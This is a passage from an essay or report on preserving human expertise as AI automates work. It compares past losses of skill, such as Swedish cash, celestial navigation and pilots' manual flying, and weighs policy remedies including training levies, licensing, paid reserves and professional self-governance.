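Sweden's cash system weakened through thousands of separate decisions. Swedish shops are allowed to refuse cash, and those that receive little of it have good reason to, because they still have to pay for counting and transport. Niklas Arvidsson, Jonas Hedman and Björn Segendorf estimated that accepting cash stops being profitable for a shop when cash falls below about 7 per cent of its sales. Each shop that refuses cash gives customers less reason to carry it, which pushes other shops towards that level. In surveys by the Riksbank,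 Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had used cash for their latest purchase fell from 39 per cent in 2010 to 13 per cent in 2018.

Cash is also a national backup, because people can still use it when a power cut or cyberattack stops electronic payments. Even people who always pay by card benefit from this backup, but they don't pay shops to keep accepting cash. In 2021 the state began requiring large banks to provide cash services, as a parliamentary committee had proposed in 2018. In 2024 the government's civil defence brochure advised households to keep enough cash for a week, and an official inquiry proposed requiring some businesses and public bodies to accept cash.

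The banks' new duty took less than three years to arrange, compared with nine years between submarine launches. Banks bear much of the cost, so there is no single public figure to compare with the £1.35 billion overrun. The state also had a much easier task because it acted while about one purchase in eight still involved cash and people still knew how to handle it. However, making banks supply cash doesn't make shops accept it or people carry it, so Sweden has preserved part of the reserve but has not restored the old system.

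### Navigation by the stars

By 2006 the US Naval Academy had stopped teaching future officers to find a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It resumed these lessons in 2015, amid concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system.

The academy could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. Merchant ship officers still had to learn it, so there were instructors, textbooks and sextants, which measure the angle of a star above the horizon. The US Naval Observatory also still helped publish the yearly tables of star positions.

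The Navy has resumed teaching the method, and the new course began with about three hours of classes. That is enough to introduce the method but not to make someone reliable on a moving deck at night. Full proficiency would take much more practice.

### What makes a loss reversible

The cases differ in how much was left to rebuild from.

| | Teachers | Written procedures | Equipment | Continuing demand |
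|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper records in Irish hospitals | Older colleagues | Staff had to design new forms | Easy to obtain | Little |
| Navigation by the stars | Merchant navy instructors | Textbooks and yearly tables | Sextants still on sale | Merchant ships |
| Cash in Sweden | Most adults | Hardly necessary | Mostly still in place | About one purchase in eight in 2018 |
| British submarines | Many had left the yard | Old designs, but a new class and new software | The yard remained | No new class to build for years |

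Written procedures alone are not enough to rebuild a lost skill. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons agency needed more of a secret material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and most of the people who had made the material were gone. Even after engineers reconstructed the original process, the product was not right, because an impurity in the old ingredients had been essential. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down. GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had spent about $69 million on the problem.

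Continuing demand does the most to preserve the other three. It gives teachers a living, keeps manufacturers in business and exposes errors in written instructions. The demand can come from a different group, as it did from merchant ships. A profession might similarly keep a skill alive if some clients, regulators or countries still wanted the work done without AI.

Software engineering and contract review skills would be fairly easy to rebuild today. Plenty of people learned the work before generative AI, textbooks cover much of it, and it requires little special equipment. Rebuilding would take longer as those people retired. Suppose a profession needs 1,000 experts, each expert can train two new experts every five years, and nobody retires. The profession would have enough experts after five years if 400 were left when rebuilding began, but only after 15 years if 100 were left. For the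 agency in the opening example, those ten extra years without a fallback would cost another 100.

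## Which rules and payments change the incentive?

An agency may close a team that would take ten years to rebuild because most of the loss would fall on others, because it cannot see how few such teams remain, or because its managers will have left before the loss is felt. Governments and professions already have remedies for all three problems. Most of these remedies are older than generative AI, so there is some evidence of what they achieve and how people evade them.

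### Levies and grants for training

A training levy takes money from all employers and returns some of it to those that train. Suppose training a beginner costs a firm $30,000, and her new skills will be worth $20,000 to that firm and $25,000 to other employers. The firm would lose $10,000, so it does not train her, although the training is worth $45,000 in total. Now suppose the government charges every firm $15,000 a year and pays a grant of $15,000 for each beginner trained. A firm that trains one beginner is $5,000 better off than one that trains nobody. If every firm trains one, each gets its levy back, loses $10,000 on its own trainee and gains an average of $25,000 from other firms' trainees, for a net gain of $15,000.

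A firm owes the levy whether or not it trains, so only the grant changes its decision. In this example, any grant above 10 would be enough. The levy funds the grant, partly with money from firms that would otherwise benefit from other firms' training without contributing. But firms that would have trained anyway can also claim the grant, and paying them produces no extra training.

Since April 2017, UK employers with a yearly pay bill above £3 million have paid an Apprenticeship Levy of 0.5 per cent of the excess (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021, *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes*). An employer with a pay bill of £10 million pays £35,000. In the period the paper covers, the money for staff in England went into an account in the employer's name, the government added 10 per cent, and the employer had 24 months to spend it on apprenticeships.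 An employer that trained nobody lost the money in its account, but that money did not go to the firms that had trained its staff.

The levy account pays for an apprentice's courses and assessment but not her wages, so it does little about the problem Garicano describes, in which a junior's work no longer covers her salary. If an apprentice earns £25,000, does work worth £15,000 and takes a £6,000 course, the account pays for the course and her employer loses £10,000. If AI reduces the value of her work to £5,000, the employer loses £20,000.

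Patrignani and colleagues compared employers just above the £3 million threshold with similar employers that did not pay. Between 2015/16 and 2018/19, the payers' apprenticeship starts rose relative to the others' by 0.1 to 0.5 per 100 employees, depending on the level of apprenticeship and how much the employer had trained before. These increases were large compared with the payers' initial rates of about one start per 100 employees at the lower levels and one per 1,000 at the higher levels. The researchers found no sign that employers had cut other training to make room for apprenticeships.

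Over the same years, however, total apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 500,000 a year to 390,000. Part of the levy payers' relative gain may reflect the decline among smaller employers, some of which may have had trouble getting funding. The government also tightened the rules on the length and content of apprenticeships around that time, so the study cannot isolate the levy's effect.

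#### Training under a new label

Employers can get levy money back by calling existing training an apprenticeship. *Runaway training*, a report by the British think tank EDSK, says 46 per cent of apprentices had already worked for their employer for at least six months. Two thirds of those starting higher-level apprenticeships over two years were 25 or older. The report puts spending on management training and professional development courses at £551 million. It also cites a National Audit Office finding that the government knew some employers were using apprenticeships to replace training they would have provided anyway.

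Such courses may be useful, but they do not bring beginners into a profession. The Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025) reports that apprenticeship numbers were 34 per cent lower than in 2015-16, and 40 per cent lower among under-19s. Employers' overall investment in training had fallen by 26 per cent since 2005. The CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff, concludes that the levy has so far failed to achieve its aims. This conclusion is compatible with Patrignani and colleagues' result, because the levy could have slowed a decline without reversing it. The decline in investment also started long before the levy.

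The government is replacing the scheme with a Growth and Skills Levy. Skills England's *Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships* (2026) describes plans to offer foundation and shorter apprenticeships and to move money towards younger learners. Since January 2026, the levy has funded new master's-level apprenticeships only for people under 22, with a few exceptions. This removes one of the easiest ways to relabel courses for senior staff as apprenticeships. But Edge Foundation's *Flex Without Compromise* warns that letting employers spend the levy on other kinds of training could again divert money from young people.

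France gives firms a stronger incentive to take on trainees. Firms with at least 250 employees pay an extra contribution if apprentices and similar trainees make up less than 5 per cent of their staff. A firm just below 5 per cent can reduce its bill by taking on another trainee, whereas a British firm owes the same levy either way.

Employers can also time training to collect a subsidy. From 1998, Dutch employers could claim an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (2004) that workers just over 40 received 15 to 20 per cent more training than those just under 40. Most of the difference arose because employers had postponed training for workers about to turn 40, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have overstated the subsidy's effect.

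Lovett suggests subsidies, tax credits and matching funds for employers that keep training beginners where AI has taken over the work beginners used to learn from. To prevent relabelling, a government could pay only for newly hired beginners and hold back part of the money until they pass a test without AI. Employers would then prefer recruits who were already likely to pass, so the payment might have to reward improvement rather than the final score.

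Some public money goes directly to learners, who often cannot borrow to pay for training. Since July 2026, US students have been able to use Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from poorer families, for job training courses as short as eight weeks. The grants help with course fees, but they do not help a beginner in Ide's model, who needs to pay an expert to take her on.

### Licences that require supervised work

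If a law reserves certain work for licence holders, and people must work under supervision to get a licence, the profession has to keep some junior posts. A would-be solicitor in England and Wales, for example, needs two years of qualifying work experience. In Friebel and colleagues' model, hiring recovers because firms that run short of senior staff have to train juniors. A licensing law can preserve that need even when AI could do the juniors' work, as long as a licensed person still has to do the senior work.

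The duty falls on the beginner, though, and no firm has to offer her a place, so each firm can still wait for others to train the people it will hire. In Ontario, would-be lawyers normally spend several months working under an experienced lawyer, but there were too few places. From 2014 the province's law society let some of them take a course and a shorter work placement instead. If AI reduced the number of places, other professions would face the same choice between keeping people out and weakening the requirement.

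Licensing also costs clients and excluded workers a great deal. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013) that having a licence is associated with about 18 per cent higher pay in the United States, though part of that may reflect differences in ability that their survey did not capture. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared neighbouring areas across state borders in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019) and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent.

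A licensing law can therefore reduce a profession's fallback competence even if it improves training. If the law cuts membership by a fifth, the share of members who can work unaided has to rise by a quarter to make up for it.

The content of the requirement therefore matters. Most US states used to require accountants to have about five years of university study and one year of supervised work. John Barrios found in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* that requiring the fifth year of study had reduced the number of new accountants by about 15 per cent without making them better. Since January 2026, Ohio has let candidates replace that year with a second year of work experience, and other states have passed similar laws. The states were responding to a shortage of accountants, not to AI, but the new route gives beginners more practice at a lower cost if firms still have work for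 them.

A licensed person could also sign off on AI's work without checking it, or give a junior tasks that teach her nothing. Lovett's alternative is a voluntary credential for people who have shown that they can work without AI. It would exclude nobody and cost little, but it would preserve skill only if clients would pay more for people who held the credential. Kleiner and Krueger found that government certification, which does not bar uncertified people from doing the work, has much less effect on pay than a licence.

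### Counting and paying for a reserve

A levy can increase the number of trained people even if no one knows how many are needed. In the threshold example, the 100 agencies lost their fallback because none could see that only 40 teams were left. A government could count the teams, choose 40 agencies and pay each $1 million a year to keep its team. Those agencies would lose the payment if they closed their teams, so they would no longer have to guess whether their teams mattered. If all 100 agencies shared the cost, each would pay $0.4 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $3 million.

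In practice the reserve would need spare teams. If each team independently has a 90 per cent chance of being ready when called, all 40 will be ready less than 2 per cent of the time. With 50 teams, at least 40 will be ready about 99 per cent of the time, and each agency's share of the cost rises only to 0.5.

A real government would not know in advance that the threshold is 40, but it could learn more from rehearsals, for instance by having 40 teams run one day's payments by hand. Unannounced rehearsals would also expose agencies that named the same retired expert twice or listed people who had not done the work for years. Some agencies that had maintained teams at their own expense would ask for payment too, so the government would pay for some protection it already had.

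The European Union has set up a reserve of this kind for large cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, private security companies commit in advance to helping governments and essential services. The EU's cybersecurity agency received €36 million to run the reserve for three years. If nobody needs the companies' help, clients can use the prepaid time to test and improve their defences, which keeps the reserve from looking like a waste of money.

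These companies work for other clients all year, so their staff stay in practice. A government that wanted a reserve of people who could assess benefit claims without AI might be the only customer for that skill, and would then have to pay for their practice as well as their standby time. It could instead put the duty on a few organisations that still had the means, as Sweden did when it required large banks to provide cash services.

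A proposed US law would improve data on jobs but not on skills. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies report how many people they had dismissed, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI. The reports could show a profession's intake falling years before it ran short of experts. But each employer would judge for itself whether AI was the reason.

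A government that needs savings before an election can also cancel a public reserve. Contracts that last longer than a term of office would make that harder.

### Making managers count later losses

If managers are the problem, an organisation can pay their bonuses later. A bonus based on the first four years would reward the manager in the earlier example for a saving of 4, because the losses of 3 a year begin only in the sixth year. A bonus calculated at the end of the eighth year would be based on a total loss of 1. This change costs the owners little, although managers may want higher pay for waiting. A manager who has left can still blame his successor for the loss, and no bonus scheme makes him consider harm to other organisations.

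A rule that requires people to practise without automation works differently because it binds each successive manager. It is also less drastic than capping AI's accuracy, since developers can still make the tool as good as possible. Aviation has the longest experience with such rules.

#### What pilots remember

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer, but only two still practised this even occasionally. They could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft.

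The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where a pilot who cannot see the runway has to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also turned off the warnings of instrument failure and gave the pilots false readings. Almost all the pilots noticed something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the alarm, and half of them did so at least four times.

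The study did not test the pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more mistakes. Monitoring the automation closely may help preserve skill, although some pilots may simply be better at both paying attention and avoiding mistakes. Casner and colleagues also warn that their reassuring result about aircraft handling assumes thorough initial training, which later pilots may not get.

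These results are worrying for professions that have turned to AI. The pilots did worst at keeping track of a complicated situation and noticing when something did not fit. Programmers and lawyers spend most of their working time on these tasks and almost none on anything like holding an aircraft steady.

#### What the regulator asks for

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, requires airline pilots to train in flying certain manoeuvres by hand, including recovery from a stall and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. For ordinary flights, it only gives advice. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, and let the captain decide when it is safe. It advises against quotas for hand flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.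 An FAA safety alert (2022) also refers airlines to Casner and colleagues' study.

A pilot can pass a familiar test without being ready for a real failure. The FAA accepts that many of the exercises are well known and repetitive, and recommends adding unexpected ones. In one experiment, pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

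In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to promote manual flying, but it is difficult to tell whether they do. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the agency had not checked whether airlines followed the advice and had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 per cent of flight time.

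Later surveys suggest that many airlines still discourage practice. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that in a 2019 survey by the airlines' international association, only 36 per cent of pilots said their employer's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines, about 30 per cent of whom admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. All the European airlines surveyed said they provided practice both in simulators and on ordinary flights, but the survey is too small to show much about the industry.

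Respondents also said that pilots avoid practising because they fear the flight recorder will show a deviation and get them into trouble. The data a regulator could use to measure how much pilots practise can therefore discourage them from practising. Airlines might avoid this by promising not to punish small errors during planned practice.

Airlines pay for simulator time, while practice on ordinary flights exposes passengers to some risk. FlightGlobal reports European concerns that airlines that allow such practice have more unstable landing approaches. None of these surveys shows whether practicing this way prevents more accidents than it causes.

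#### Could medicine or software do the same?

Medicine could copy much of this system. Doctors have licences, regulators and regular training, and hospitals can simulate many emergencies. Lovett suggests periodic assessment without AI as part of continuing education. Switching AI off for real patients is harder to justify. The Polish colonoscopies found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 with AI than without it. If AI caused that difference, switching it off for every tenth patient would mean missing adenomas in about three more patients per 1,000 examined.

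Hospitals could avoid most of that harm by having doctors give their own opinion before they see the AI's, as one group did in Everett and colleagues' trial. But a hurried doctor could enter a careless first opinion and wait for the AI's answer, so the hospital would have to check the first opinions too.

Practising without AI is cheaper and safer in software. An employer can put a fault into a copy of its system and ask engineers to find it without AI, and nobody gets hurt if they fail. But most software engineers have no licence, and no regulator can require them to practise. Rules for particular industries could cover some of them. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A bank regulator could ask for proof that the staff named in such a plan can do the work it assigns them.

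### Whether a profession can govern itself

Professions could also make their own rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule limited each farmer's use of the shared pasture to what he could support himself, and his neighbours could easily check that he obeyed it.

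Lovett lists the eight conditions that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements and proposes that professional associations experiment with them. The table applies each condition to a profession whose members and employers come and go and often cross borders.

| Ostrom's condition | What helps a profession | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register of licensed members | Employers anywhere can hire them, and many professions have no register |
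| Costs in proportion to benefits | Employers could pay according to how many experienced people they hire | Most associations collect fees from members, whoever employs them |
| Users help make the rules | Members can vote | Employers and people who never found a first job usually cannot |
| Monitoring | Associations can count trainees | Testing unaided skill is expensive |
| Penalties that start small | Associations can warn, fine or expel members | They rarely have power over employers |
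| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Many professions have tribunals | Few tribunals can settle a dispute between employers in two countries |
| Freedom to organise | The law recognises many associations | Competition law may forbid rival employers to agree on hiring or automation |
| Local rules within wider ones | Aviation has national regulators and international standards | Most licences stop at the border |

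A single country's medical profession comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but software engineering meets few of them. Lovett likewise expects associations in medicine, law and engineering to have a better chance than those in technology or financial analysis. He presents his proposals as hypotheses, and nobody has yet shown that an association can preserve skills that AI would otherwise erode.

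The most serious obstacle is that employers decide how many beginners to hire, while associations mostly govern individuals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that promises between firms fail when each firm gains by breaking its own. The communities Ostrom studied relied on monitoring and penalties as well as promises. In the example where each of the 100 agencies gains 0.97 by cutting its team, an association that detects every cut must fine each one more than 0.97 to deter it. If it detects only half of the cuts, the fine must be above 1.94. An employer that can leave the association or move the work abroad can avoid the fine in either case.

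Existing members may also have an incentive to keep beginners out, because experienced people earn more when there are few of them. They may vote for restrictive rules and call this protecting standards. To counter this, an association would need to give beginners and employers a say, which few do now.

Football has solved part of the problem for international transfers. When a club buys a player from a club in another country, FIFA, the sport's world governing body, requires 5 per cent of the fee to go to the clubs that trained him between the ages of 12 and 23. FIFA can enforce this because a club cannot field a player without registering him. A similar charge on hiring experienced engineers would pay the firms that trained them, but it would need a register of where each engineer had trained. Employers would also recover part of the charge by offering lower wages. In 2010 the EU's highest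 court accepted that clubs may claim compensation for training a young player who leaves, as long as the amount reflects what the training cost.

### Matching remedies to faults

The table shows which faults each remedy can correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas designed one of these remedies, the automation tax, to address lost sales. To protect competence, a government would have to base the tax rate on lost expertise instead, which nobody has measured.

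| Remedy | Unpaid benefits to others | Unseen threshold | Short horizon | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy with training grants | Yes | Only if grants rise as numbers approach the threshold | Partly, because the grant arrives early | All employers that owe the levy |
| Subsidy from general taxes | Yes | Only if payments rise as numbers approach the threshold | Partly, because the money arrives early | Taxpayers |
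| Licence with supervised work | Partly, because no firm has to train | No | Partly, because managers cannot waive the rule | Beginners and clients |
| Required practice without automation | Partly, because it sets a minimum | No, but tests can contribute to a count | Yes | Employers |
| Public count and paid reserve | Yes, in emergencies | Yes | Only if contracts outlast governments | Taxpayers or the organisations protected |
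| Rules made by the profession | Only if it can penalise employers | Yes, if it counts unaided skill | Partly | Members |
| Delayed bonuses | No | No | Yes | Managers |
| Automation tax | Yes, at the right rate | No, if the rate stays fixed | Partly, because the charge comes early | Firms that automate |
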